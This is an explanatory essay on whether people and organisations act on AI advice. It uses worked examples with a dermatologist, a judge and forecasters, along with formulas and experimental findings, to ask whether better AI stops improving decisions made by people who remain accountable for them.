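# Do people and organisations act on AI advice? Trust, accountability and the limits on its usefulness

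## What AI advice is and what the plateau claim says

AI advice is a recommendation, prediction or answer from an artificial intelligence system that a person may accept, adapt or reject before deciding. Doctors receive it when software reads a scan, judges when a bail file includes a risk score, and loan officers when a model rates an applicant. The person remains accountable for the decision. Research on AI advice borrows the judge-advisor system from earlier work by psychologists on how people take advice from one another. In this set-up, one party advises and the other, the "judge", makes the final decision. The practical question is whether people use AI advice well enough for better AI to produce better decisions. If their use of it does not improve as AI becomes more capable, the result could be a utility plateau, a point beyond which better AI improves decisions little.

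### A doctor and a contrary reading

A dermatologist examines a mole and judges it harmless. She then opens the clinic's image-analysis software, which classes the same mole as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The software's output is advice because nothing happens to the patient until she decides. If the clinic let the software order biopsies without a doctor approving each case, it would be delegating the decision. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review in organisational psychology, similarly distinguishes advisory systems from those that act alone and those that act unless a human overseer steps in. With that last kind of system, the machine's choice stands if the doctor does nothing, even if an organisation chart shows her as the decision-maker.

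If the dermatologist keeps her diagnosis, her decision is an override, meaning it departs from the system's recommendation. If she switches, her case counts towards uptake, the share of disagreements in which people switch to the AI's advice. The biopsy shows whether she chose correctly. When she and the system disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right, so there are four possible results, because she can be right or wrong whether she keeps her diagnosis or switches.

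| Doctor's first view | AI advice | Doctor's final view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Mistake corrected |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first view | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first view | AI error caught |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance |

Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right, and overreliance is accepting advice that is wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures both only in cases where the doctor and the software initially disagreed, because when they agree from the start, nobody can tell who relied on whom. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes an older convention that also counts a doctor as overreliant if the doctor was already wrong and the AI wrongly confirmed the answer. Two studies can therefore report different rates of overreliance for identical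 behaviour.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, is one cause of overreliance, not another name for it. The dermatologist might check the image for ten minutes and still accept a wrong reading. She might also accept a right one without looking, in which case the bias does no harm. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human adviser to an algorithm of equal or better quality, and algorithm appreciation is the reverse. To detect either, a researcher has to compare advisers, because a dermatologist who ignores the software may ignore her colleagues just as readily. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) makes this point and adds that later writers used "aversion" more broadly than its original meaning, a loss of confidence after seeing an algorithm err.

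### Trust, reliance and answering for the result

Trust is a person's belief that the adviser is competent and reliable, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what people do with the advice, and researchers measure it from their decisions. Schemmer and colleagues give an example of reliance without trust, in which a customer distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. The dermatologist could do the opposite, trusting the software in general but rejecting this one reading because a hair crosses the image. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

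Researchers do not consistently separate trust in advice from acting on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) treats trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to a readiness to act than to a belief. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) goes further and measures trust by how far people move towards the advice. It is therefore worth checking whether a headline about rising or falling trust in AI is based on observed decisions.

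The dermatologist must also answer for her diagnosis. Accountability is the expectation that one must justify a decision and bear its consequences. Her head of department may ask why she overrode the software, whether or not the patient came to harm. Liability is the narrower legal duty to pay or face sanction for harm, and it can fall on a party that never examined the mole, such as the hospital that employs her. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives accountability as a reason for keeping a person in the process, because a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer legally and ethically for a decision.

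Either pressure could make people more or less likely to follow the advice. A doctor who expects to explain her decision may examine the advice more closely and reject more of it. Or she may follow the software to protect herself, because she thinks a missed cancer will look worse if the log shows that she overrode it.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Many judgements are matters of degree, and counting switches misses smaller movements. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice:

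Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the dermatologist first puts the chance of melanoma at 10 per cent, the software gives 50 per cent, and she settles on 20. The weight of advice is (20 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way towards the software's estimate. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice and a value of 1 that she adopted it fully. If her clinic biopsies every mole above 15 per cent, her revised estimate leads to a biopsy that her first would not have, but with a threshold of 30 per cent neither estimate leads to one.

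The measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Logg and colleagues follow the usual practice of resetting values above 1 to 1 and values below 0 to 0, so a doctor who moves her estimate away from the advice counts the same as one who doesn't change it. Averages can also mislead. Love and colleagues explain that a mean of 0.3 could describe a person who always moves about 30% of the way towards the advice, or one who ignores it seven times in ten and adopts it fully the other three.

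Measuring either uptake or weight of advice requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Experimenters get one by having participants decide, see the advice and decide again. Many workplaces show the advice together with the case, so only agreement with the AI is visible. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this measure mixes real reliance with cases where the person would have given the same answer anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in two-step experiments may anchor on their first answer, so a low uptake figure could partly reflect the procedure.

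None of these measures shows whether people follow the right advice. Following the right advice takes discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, which is different from a general readiness to follow advice. Berger and colleagues model the two separately. To see why, suppose the software contradicts each of three doctors 100 times on yes-or-no questions and is right 70 times.

- The first doctor follows 80 per cent of the advice whether it is right or wrong. She gains 56 correct answers from good advice and keeps 6 by resisting bad advice, 62 in all.
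- The second follows 80 per cent of the right advice and only 20 per cent of the wrong. She reaches 80 correct answers, although she follows the software less often overall.
- The third follows everything and gets 70.

The third doctor is more accurate than the first without telling correct advice from incorrect advice, because the software is right more often than not. Accuracy can therefore improve when people follow advice more often, even if their judgement is no better. For this reason, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separate rates for following correct advice and overriding incorrect advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses from relying too much or too little and losses from failing to tell cases apart.

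The remaining two terms, augmentation and synergy, are benchmarks for success. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that they do better than both people alone and AI alone. If the dermatologist alone gets 80 diagnoses in 100 right, the software alone 90, and the two together 86, the clinic has augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, observe that augmentation is a sensible goal where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Where nothing rules it out, a clinic with those figures would need a reason to let the doctor make the final decision, because the software alone is more accurate.

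### Four things people call adoption

An organisation that reports "adopting" AI may mean any of four things: its staff have access to a tool, they consult it, they change decisions because of it, or outcomes improve. The Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) describes adoption as a continuum rather than a yes-or-no state, running from none, through shallow use on simple tasks, to deep use embedded in core work. The continuum helps managers plan a rollout, but for the plateau claim it matters more which of the four things has increased, because each can rise while the next stays flat.

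Access is the easiest to raise. A hospital group can give all its dermatologists access in a day by buying licences, but they may never open the software. Consultation can increase without affecting decisions, for instance if the program starts automatically with each image, or if doctors open it mainly for cases they already find easy and it confirms their view. Management could increase the number of changed decisions overnight by telling doctors to defer to the software. But if the software is wrong in half of the cases where it disagrees with them, then on yes-or-no questions deferring to it adds as many errors as it corrects. Even a corrected diagnosis doesn't help the patient if the clinic never books the biopsy.

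The number of people who use AI may also not reflect how much they use it. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan shows the share of adults who use generative AI alongside the share of working hours in which they use it. Neither figure measures whether that use changed a decision.

The plateau claim is about the later levels. It is interesting when people consult the advice but improvements in the advice still don't improve their decisions. If nobody in a hospital opens the software, a better version won't help either, but the remedy there is to get people to open it.

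### Two versions of the plateau claim

The weak version of the claim is that the gains from more capable AI level off as long as the arrangement stays fixed, with AI advising and a person deciding. Schoeffer and colleagues note that even if every recommendation is correct, the final decisions will not all be correct unless the person follows every recommendation. If dermatologists accept half of the correct advice that contradicts them, flawless software still leaves half of their mistakes in place. A short formula gives the exact limit.

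To test this version, a researcher would keep the doctors, the screen and the rules the same and supply advice of increasing accuracy. If the doctors' final decisions kept improving across the whole range, that would count against it. The test needs at least three levels of accuracy to show whether the gains taper off. The researcher would also have to rule out two other explanations for a plateau. The doctors may already get nearly every case right, or the newer model may be no better at reading moles despite scoring higher on other tasks.

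The accuracy of doctors using AI might rise with each version of the software, but more slowly than the accuracy of the software alone. The gap between the two then widens, and some of the software's improvement is wasted. This shortfall becomes a plateau only if the doctors' accuracy levels off, though the two are easy to confuse.

The strong version, which drops the condition, is that usefulness levels off however capable AI becomes. This is a far bolder claim because it covers every way of organising the work. A clinic could delegate the clear cases to AI. Or it could have a person and an AI system judge independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they differ, as Berger and colleagues propose. More capable AI might also give reasons that help doctors recognise when it is right, so that discrimination improves along with the advice. If decisions or outcomes kept improving with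 capability under any one of these, the strong version would be false for that kind of work.

Under the strong version of the plateau claim, the limit does not depend on having AI advise while a person decides. Advisory experiments all use that arrangement, so no number of flat results from them can establish the strong version. It might still hold in a field where the law requires a person to decide each case and people's use of advice never improves, but the limit would then come partly from a rule that legislators could change.

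### What each kind of evidence can show

Narayanan's slides match stages in the spread of a technology to different measures: benchmarks for raw capability, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the slower adaptation that follows. The evidence on AI advice can be divided in a similar way. Formal models show what must follow if people take up advice at a given rate, but they don't test whether people do. Laboratory experiments can vary the adviser, the accuracy or the penalty for error one at a time, so they are the best source of evidence on causes, including the effects of blame and legal exposure. However, Raees and Papangelis point out that the participants are mostly laypeople, often working on tasks outside their expertise. Meta-analyses pool such experiments, though Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*,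 caution that putting results on a common scale does not make a gain in speed equivalent to a gain in accuracy.

Clinical trials involve working doctors and real patients and can follow a decision through to its outcome, but a trial usually tests one version of one system, which may be out of date when the results appear. Court and agency records show officials overriding advice in real cases, with their careers at stake, but rarely show what would have happened had they decided otherwise. Company field studies can measure productivity and profit in firms that chose to take part. Surveys and usage figures cover the most people and mainly measure access, consultation and stated trust. Laws and legal cases establish who must make a decision and who is liable for a bad one, but only behavioural evidence can show how closely the decision-maker reads the advice.

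## Models of how advice accuracy becomes decision accuracy

How much a dermatologist gains from better software depends on four rates. Let *h* be her accuracy alone and *a* the software's accuracy. When the software contradicts her, she takes up a share *u* of its right advice and rejects a share *r* of its wrong advice. She can reach the right answer in three ways:

- She and the software are both right, which happens in a share *ah* of cases.
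- She is wrong, the software is right and she switches: *a*(1 − *h*)*u*.
- She is right, the software is wrong and she keeps her view: (1 − *a*)*hr*.

Adding these up gives the formula:

Decision accuracy = *ah* + *a*(1 − *h*)*u* + (1 − *a*)*hr*

Berger and colleagues use the same formula with different symbols. It assumes that nobody abandons an answer that matches the software's, and that errors are independent, meaning that a dermatologist is no more likely to misdiagnose a mole that the software gets wrong than any other mole.

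### The ceiling on a yes-or-no decision

Suppose the dermatologist is right about 70 per cent of moles. For the other two rates, we can use the averages Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets: people followed 34 per cent of correct advice that contradicted them and rejected 80 per cent of wrong advice.

| AI accuracy | Both right | Mistakes corrected | AI errors caught | Decision accuracy |
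|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.560 | 0.082 | 0.112 | 0.754 |
| 0.90 | 0.630 | 0.092 | 0.056 | 0.778 |
| 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.802 |

The software's accuracy rises by 20 percentage points, but hers rises by less than five, or about a quarter of a point for each point the software gains. Much of the software's improvement is on moles she had already judged correctly, where she would have rejected bad advice four times in five anyway. On the moles she had judged wrongly, she accepts only about a third of the software's corrections.

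With perfect software, the formula reaches its maximum, *h* + (1 − *h*)*u*. *When not to help* (2025), a model of when an AI system should offer advice, starts from this case. The advice is free of errors, so a person who follows it is always right, and one who ignores it relies on their own judgement.

With fixed rates, though, decision accuracy rises slowly in a straight line until the AI is perfect. The software working alone improves faster, so its lead over the dermatologist using it grows from about 5 points at an AI accuracy of 0.80 to 20 points when it is perfect. At these rates, she does better with the software than without it once its accuracy passes 0.58, but above 0.74 the software does better without her, so synergy is possible only between those two figures.

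If she accepted 71 per cent of right advice from perfect software, rather than 34 per cent, her accuracy would be 0.913 instead of 0.802. (In Berger and colleagues' data, a second person, judging independently, sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time when it was right.) If uptake climbed steadily from 0.34 to 0.71 as the software's accuracy went from 0.80 to 0.90 to 1.00, her accuracy would go from 0.754 to 0.828 to 0.913, and the second gain would be larger than the first. At full deference, where *u* is 1 and *r* is 0, her accuracy equals *a* and rises as fast as the software's. Whether her accuracy plateaus therefore depends on how uptake changes as the software improves.

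The assumption of independent errors is probably false. Berger and colleagues' independent second judges rejected wrong AI answers only 47 per cent of the time, which suggests that people and AI systems often misjudge the same cases. In the extreme case where the dermatologist misjudges every mole that the software misjudges, her assisted accuracy at an AI accuracy of 0.80 is 0.734, not 0.754. Perfect software makes no errors for her to share, so her maximum assisted accuracy stays at 0.802. Improving the software from 0.80 to perfect therefore raises her accuracy by 0.068 when errors are shared, compared with 0.048 when they are independent.

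### How often people consult the AI

The formula applies only when the person sees the advice. If she consults the software in a share *c* of cases, and her choice of cases is unrelated to their difficulty, her overall accuracy is *h* plus *c* times the gain from advice.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) provides a figure for *c* from a forecasting experiment in which participants had to enter a code to see the AI's advice. In each of two conditions with a ten-character code, participants tried to get the advice in about 42 per cent of rounds. They succeeded in 29.7 per cent of rounds in one condition and 19.6 per cent in the other. Of 69 participants, 20 never consulted the AI in the ten rounds that required a code, and three consulted it every time. These results show that a little effort can keep many people from seeing advice at all, but the obstacle was artificial,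 so the rates are no guide to how often a clinic's doctors would open a program.

If the dermatologist consults perfect software in 29.7 per cent of cases and follows it every time, her accuracy is 0.70 + 0.297 × 0.30, or 0.789. She would reach 0.802 if she saw the advice in every case and accepted 34 per cent of the corrections. If she consults the software in 29.7 per cent of cases and accepts 34 per cent of its corrections, her accuracy is only 0.730.

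These figures would be too pessimistic if the dermatologist knew when she needed help. She is wrong about 30 per cent of moles, so if she consulted perfect software on only those and followed it, she would get every case right. People decide whether to ask for advice partly by how confident they feel. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan events such as a staff retreat and let them request a plan from an AI system. Participants requested it more when they had confidence in the AI and less when they had confidence in themselves. But a dermatologist who is confident in a wrong diagnosis would not consult the software when she needs it most.

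The same study gives a reason to expect people to consult AI more as it becomes more capable. People who generally believed AI could do more were more likely to ask for its advice, although their reliance on the text did not vary with that belief. Those who asked for advice also became more confident in the AI, while those who declined became more confident in themselves. If that carries over to repeated use, staff could divide into habitual users and non-users, and a better model would affect only the users' decisions.

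### The time it takes to check

A better model can produce work faster, but the time a person needs to review that work limits the overall speedup. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks from 44 occupations, analyse a workflow in which an expert tries the model, reviews the output and does the task herself if the output is unsatisfactory. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses their figures to calculate the largest speedup this workflow could give. The expert needs 404 minutes without AI. Review takes 109 minutes, and GPT-5, a model from 2025, takes about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft. If every draft passed review, the expert would finish about 3.6 times as fast (404 ÷ 113.5). An instant and flawless model would raise that only to 3.7 times (404 ÷ 109).

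The cap exists, but GPT-5 was far below it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated a speed-up of 1.12 times from a single try, assuming that experts redid every failed draft from scratch. Better drafts could therefore still save a lot of time. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to compare pieces of work, and an expert reviewing familiar work might be quicker.

In Lijo's model, checking also causes quality to plateau as AI improves, even if nobody uses AI badly. The longer a worker has checked a draft without finding an error, the less another minute of checking is worth. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, and one that she misses takes up 600 minutes later. She should stop once the chance of an undetected error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), about 0.85 per cent. If the AI makes errors in 10 per cent of drafts, she checks each draft for about 12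 minutes and lets errors through in 0.85 per cent of them. If a new AI model makes errors in 1 per cent, she checks for less than a minute and still lets through 0.85 per cent.

The finished work is no more accurate, because she uses the whole improvement to save time. Its accuracy stays flat until the model's error rate drops below 0.85 per cent. Checking is then no longer worthwhile, so she stops, and any further improvement in the model makes the finished work more accurate. The finished work's error rate stays exactly constant before that point only under Lijo's assumptions about how the search proceeds, and it drifts under other search patterns.

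The worker also has to know how often the AI is wrong. In Lijo's model, a worker who underestimates the error rate works faster but lets more errors through. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer passed a wrong number in 22.5 per cent of briefs when told that drafts contained errors 3 per cent of the time, and in none when told the true rate of 30 per cent.

Organisations face a related limit when AI output grows faster than the staff who can check it. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models the proportion of outputs an organisation can check as the share software can check plus the share staff have time for. If software can check 20 per cent of outputs and staff have time for half of the rest, the organisation checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent. If output then doubles with the same staff, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the total falls to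 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40 per cent. Managers can leave the remainder unused or release it unchecked. Releasing it delegates those decisions to the AI, even if formal procedures assign them to staff.

### Overlapping knowledge and the case for automation

The ceiling formula takes uptake as given. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) instead derives decision quality from what the person and the AI each know and how the person combines the two.

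They begin with the **marginal value** of the AI's information, which is how much an ideal decision-maker would reduce her error by adding it to what she already knows. This can be much larger than the AI's value alone. In one example, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy patients. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5 per cent, perhaps too low to justify treatment. Two flags based on separate evidence raise it to 83.1 per cent. The marginal value can also be close to zero, as when an accurate AI system reads the same X-ray as an expert and finds what she has already found.

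Real decision-makers do not combine evidence ideally. Amin and colleagues call the resulting loss the **behavioural penalty**, which measures how far a person's decisions are from the ideal ones given the same evidence. For squared error and similar measures, they prove that the benefit of advice equals its marginal value minus this penalty. If the penalty exceeds the marginal value, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

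**Information overlap** is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the AI draws on ten cues and the doctor has seen four of them, the overlap is 0.4. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because if the AI draws more cues at random from the same pool, the doctor will already have seen about the same share of them. The overlap would change if the AI used a new kind of sensor or if doctors turned their attention to other things.

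The mistake they study is **correlation neglect**, which means treating the AI's view as independent of one's own when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor notices a shadow on a scan, and the software flags the scan because of the same shadow. She counts the shadow twice if she takes the software's agreement as confirmation.

To put numbers on this, Amin and colleagues describe each source of knowledge by its precision, the inverse of its variance, so that higher is better. Let *T* be the combined precision of background knowledge, the person's evidence and the AI's evidence. The expected squared error of a person who neglects overlap is then:

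Assisted error = 1/*T* + 2 × overlap × AI precision/*T*²

If the evidence were independent, only 1/*T* would remain, so the rest is due to overlap. The table applies their thresholds to three levels of overlap, assuming the person's evidence is as precise as the background knowledge. The entries give the AI's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
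|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.45) | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (0.67) | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| High (0.85) | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the AI's evidence overlaps little with the person's, even a weak AI helps, because most of its evidence is new to the person. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI does harm because it has little evidence to add and the person already has much of it, and so counts it twice. The AI has to improve before it is worth consulting. With high overlap, combining the two is never best, and it makes sense to rely on the person alone until the AI is more precise, then on the AI alone.

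In all three patterns, the AI alone eventually outperforms the person using its advice. As the AI's evidence grows, the person has less to add, and double-counting eventually reduces accuracy by more than her contribution improves it. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI alone, because she could use any evidence the AI lacked. The case for automation in this model therefore depends entirely on people misusing advice, so Amin and colleagues make it conditional on people continuing to use AI as they do now.

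In this model, the assisted person's decisions are still improving when it becomes better to rely on the AI alone. With an overlap of 0.45, raising the AI's precision from 1 to 2 cuts her error from 0.433 to 0.363, but it cuts the AI's own error from 0.500 to 0.333.

Their claim that automation is "inevitable" also needs a qualification, because in their set-up the AI stops improving once it has used every cue it can access. Suppose the doctor holds half of all relevant cues, the AI can access 70 per cent, and 20 per cent are open to both. The overlap is then 0.29, and on the table's other assumptions the AI would need 2.28 times her precision to do better alone than she does with its advice, but it runs out of cues at 1.4 times. A doctor could therefore stay useful indefinitely if she learned enough unrecorded information at the bedside, even if she never stopped double-counting.

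### Does people's use of advice stay the same?

In Amin and colleagues' model, the person knows exactly how precise the AI is and gives it more weight as it improves, but she never learns how much its evidence overlaps with hers. The ceiling formula with fixed rates is more pessimistic because in it she accepts the same share of correct advice from excellent software as from mediocre software.

Experiments suggest that people can learn how accurate an AI system is if they find out the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who saw the correct answers adjusted how much they relied on a language model according to its accuracy over a small number of interactions. The researchers expected people to adjust less without those answers. Outside a laboratory, people may rarely get them, or may get them too late to learn from.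 *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave participants no feedback and found no learning over time in the group as a whole. Participants tended to stay close to their initial beliefs and treated advice that confirmed those beliefs differently from advice that contradicted them.

Fixed uptake is therefore a better assumption for some jobs than for others. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the software was right, but a dermatologist gets a laboratory result for the moles she removes and often nothing for those she leaves. Even good feedback might not cure correlation neglect, because a doctor can know the software is right nine times in ten without knowing which evidence it used. Amin and colleagues suggest training, and displays that separate new information from what the person already has.

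Uptake can also change while the AI's accuracy stays the same. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's accuracy stayed at 75 per cent while the researchers varied what participants saw. With one overall recommendation, participants responded appropriately in 61.8 per cent of trials, following the AI when it was right or overriding it when it was wrong. When the researchers added explanations and a separate recommendation for each type of input, the figure rose to 66.9 per cent. Participants followed the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and this accounted for almost all of the gain.

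In the ceiling formula, that kind of change raises *u* and lowers *r*. If both change by the same amount, decisions improve whenever the AI is more accurate than the person. For the dermatologist whose software is 90 per cent accurate, raising her uptake of right advice from 0.34 to 0.54 and lowering her rejection of wrong advice from 0.80 to 0.60 raises her accuracy from 0.778 to 0.818. An organisation could raise the ceiling this way, but a result at one level of AI accuracy cannot show whether uptake rises by itself as AI improves.

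### When a recommendation becomes the default

In the models so far, advice affects decisions only by changing what people believe. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) adds a second route, in which the recommendation becomes a default. The decision-maker chooses between a safe and a risky option, such as detaining a defendant or granting bail. Any mistake is bad, but a mistake made against the recommendation carries an extra personal penalty.

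Suppose a judge regards releasing someone who goes on to offend as four times as bad as detaining someone who would not have. She should release anyone whose risk of offending is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. Now suppose an algorithm recommends detention, and she expects to be criticised if she releases the defendant and he offends. If she regards that criticism as five times as bad as detaining someone needlessly, her limit falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 per cent. She would then detain a defendant whose risk she puts at 15 per cent after giving the algorithm's view its due weight, although she would have released him at the same estimated risk if she had not expected criticism. Accountability has changed what she wants to avoid, so better information about the defendant might not change her decision.

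McLaughlin and Spiess give institutional reasons why decision-makers may be reluctant to depart from a recommendation. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that she did not depart from accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the pre-employment test favoured the candidate. The pressure is often stronger in one direction, because an unnecessary test rarely leads to a lawsuit and nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved on bail. The reluctance can also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more sharply than gains and may measure both from the recommended option. Court records on bail judges offer a real-world test.

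The model predicts that as the extra penalty grows, people follow recommendations more and their decisions get worse or at best stay the same, because they set aside what only they know. The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases and disappears when the person is sure of the answer. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose that the algorithm issue the intimidating recommendation less often, answer "don't know" when it is unsure, or withhold risk scores in the middle of the range. Withholding a score gives a judge less information but leaves her freer to use her own.

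These predictions assume someone who would otherwise weigh the advice correctly. Pressure to conform could improve the decisions of a person who accepts only 34 per cent of right advice. The dermatologist reaches an accuracy of 0.778 with software that is 90 per cent accurate, and would reach 0.90 by always deferring to it. Fear of departing from the default would also not hold decisions back as AI approached perfection, because the default would nearly always be right. A penalty for mistakes made by following the software would be more likely to keep decision accuracy low, because it would discourage people from using the advice however good it became. McLaughlin and Spiess attach their extra penalty only to departures from the default.

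### What it would take for decisions to stop improving

Any of three changes in the dermatologist's behaviour would produce a true plateau, with her accuracy staying at 0.754 while the software improved from 0.80 to perfect. Her uptake of right advice could fall from 0.34 to 0.25 when the software reached 0.90, and to 0.18 when it was perfect. Her uptake could instead stay at 0.34 while she went from consulting the software on every mole to consulting it on 53 per cent of them. Or she could behave like Lijo's worker and use each improvement to save time.

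To find out whether any of these conditions holds in a clinic or a court, researchers have to measure uptake, rejection and consultation in the same kind of work as the AI improves. The rates of 34 and 80 per cent are averages over different people, tasks and AI systems, so they do not show how uptake changes when one system gets better.

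## Experiments on whether people listen to AI advisers

Uptake might be low because people dislike taking advice from a machine. Psychologists have tested this for more than a decade, mostly on members of the public recruited online, and the two best-known papers report conflicting results. Later experiments suggest that people do have this dislike, but that it affects their choice of adviser more than their use of the advice.

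### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five forecasting experiments. In some of them, participants predicted business students' performance from details in the students' applications, and a statistical model was more accurate using the same details. Participants first watched the model make forecasts and saw how they turned out, made forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, which in most of the experiments meant their own. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the human forecaster. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

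Letting people change the forecasts removed much of this reluctance. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers asked participants to forecast school students' test results. Only 32 per cent chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them within limits. In a second experiment, almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to two percentile points as when they could adjust them by up to ten. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them started from the model's forecasts. This supports having AI advise rather than decide, since people may be more willing to use it if they keep a little control.

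Logg and colleagues found the opposite of algorithm aversion. In one of their experiments, participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, all received the same estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. On average, they moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It was also weaker among people who make forecasts for a living, who were less accurate as a result.

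Both findings can be right, because participants in the two experiments had different information and different choices. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had seen the model make errors and had to choose between the model and a person. Logg and colleagues' participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record and could move their estimates part of the way towards its advice. A weight of 0.45 on that advice still leaves more than half on a person's own first guess. The same person could therefore give an algorithm's advice more weight than strangers' advice and still choose her own judgement over the algorithm's if she had to pick one.

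*Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference abstract, likewise links aversion to having seen the algorithm perform, and notes that evidence of aversion is scarce in judge-advisor experiments. Darrah, Cheung and colleagues, in *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, tested advice from algorithms alone and from algorithms combined with people, and again found appreciation. These laboratory results may not apply to workplaces, because people there see the software make mistakes.

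### Capability and the need for personal treatment

The largest attempt to reconcile the two sets of findings is *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025). It covers 163 studies and more than 82,000 reactions to AI in 93 kinds of decision (MIT, *How we really judge AI*, 2025). Qin and colleagues propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they think both that the AI is more capable than a person and that the task does not call for treating someone as an individual.

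People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (a small difference) when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 (a moderate difference) when either did not. For example, people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and to resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

More capable AI might satisfy the first condition without satisfying the second. A patient could accept that software recognises melanoma better than any doctor and still think it cannot take account of her history. If so, acceptance could level off in medicine while it kept rising in fraud detection. But both conditions are about what people believe, and those beliefs can change as people use AI that knows more about them.

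Many of these reactions also come from people who would not be making the decision. Someone who says she is uncomfortable with AI diagnosing cancer may be answering as a possible patient or as an onlooker. Her answer is weak evidence of whether a dermatologist would change a diagnosis after reading the software's output. Unlike an onlooker, a person making the decision loses any benefit of the advice by rejecting it.

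People's willingness to use an AI adviser also depends on how much control it would have. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people read replies from three AI advisers to everyday moral dilemmas, then considered using the same advisers for new tasks. They turned down all three in 12 per cent of choices when they could only consult an adviser, compared with 38 per cent when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, but the difference suggests that people who are reluctant to delegate to an AI may still be willing to take its advice.

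When choosing whom to ask, the same participants most often (in 40 per cent of cases) picked the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision to their own.

### Preferring a human adviser and following the AI

Surveys about imagined situations tend to find that people are averse to AI advice. University of Auckland's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (2024) describes a study in which 3,600 people in the United States were asked to imagine receiving stock-market advice from human experts, from AI, or from both together. They generally said they were less likely to follow the advice if they knew AI had a part in it.

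*Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, on the Ukrainian news site Ракурс, reports a 2026 experiment with real money by researchers at City St George's, University of London. More than 1,250 participants first said whether they wanted a human or an AI adviser, and most preferred a human. They then made initial investment decisions, received recommendations from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their choices. The researchers compared the first and final decisions and found that the AI's advice had influenced people just as much as the human's.

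The researchers compare this to learning styles, where a person may prefer to watch a video but learn more from a text. In the ceiling formula, dislike of AI would reduce how often people consult it but not uptake once they have seen the advice. The experiment could not measure whether dislike reduces consultation because it gave everyone advice whether they wanted it or not. The two kinds of adviser can also have equal influence even when people give too little weight to both.

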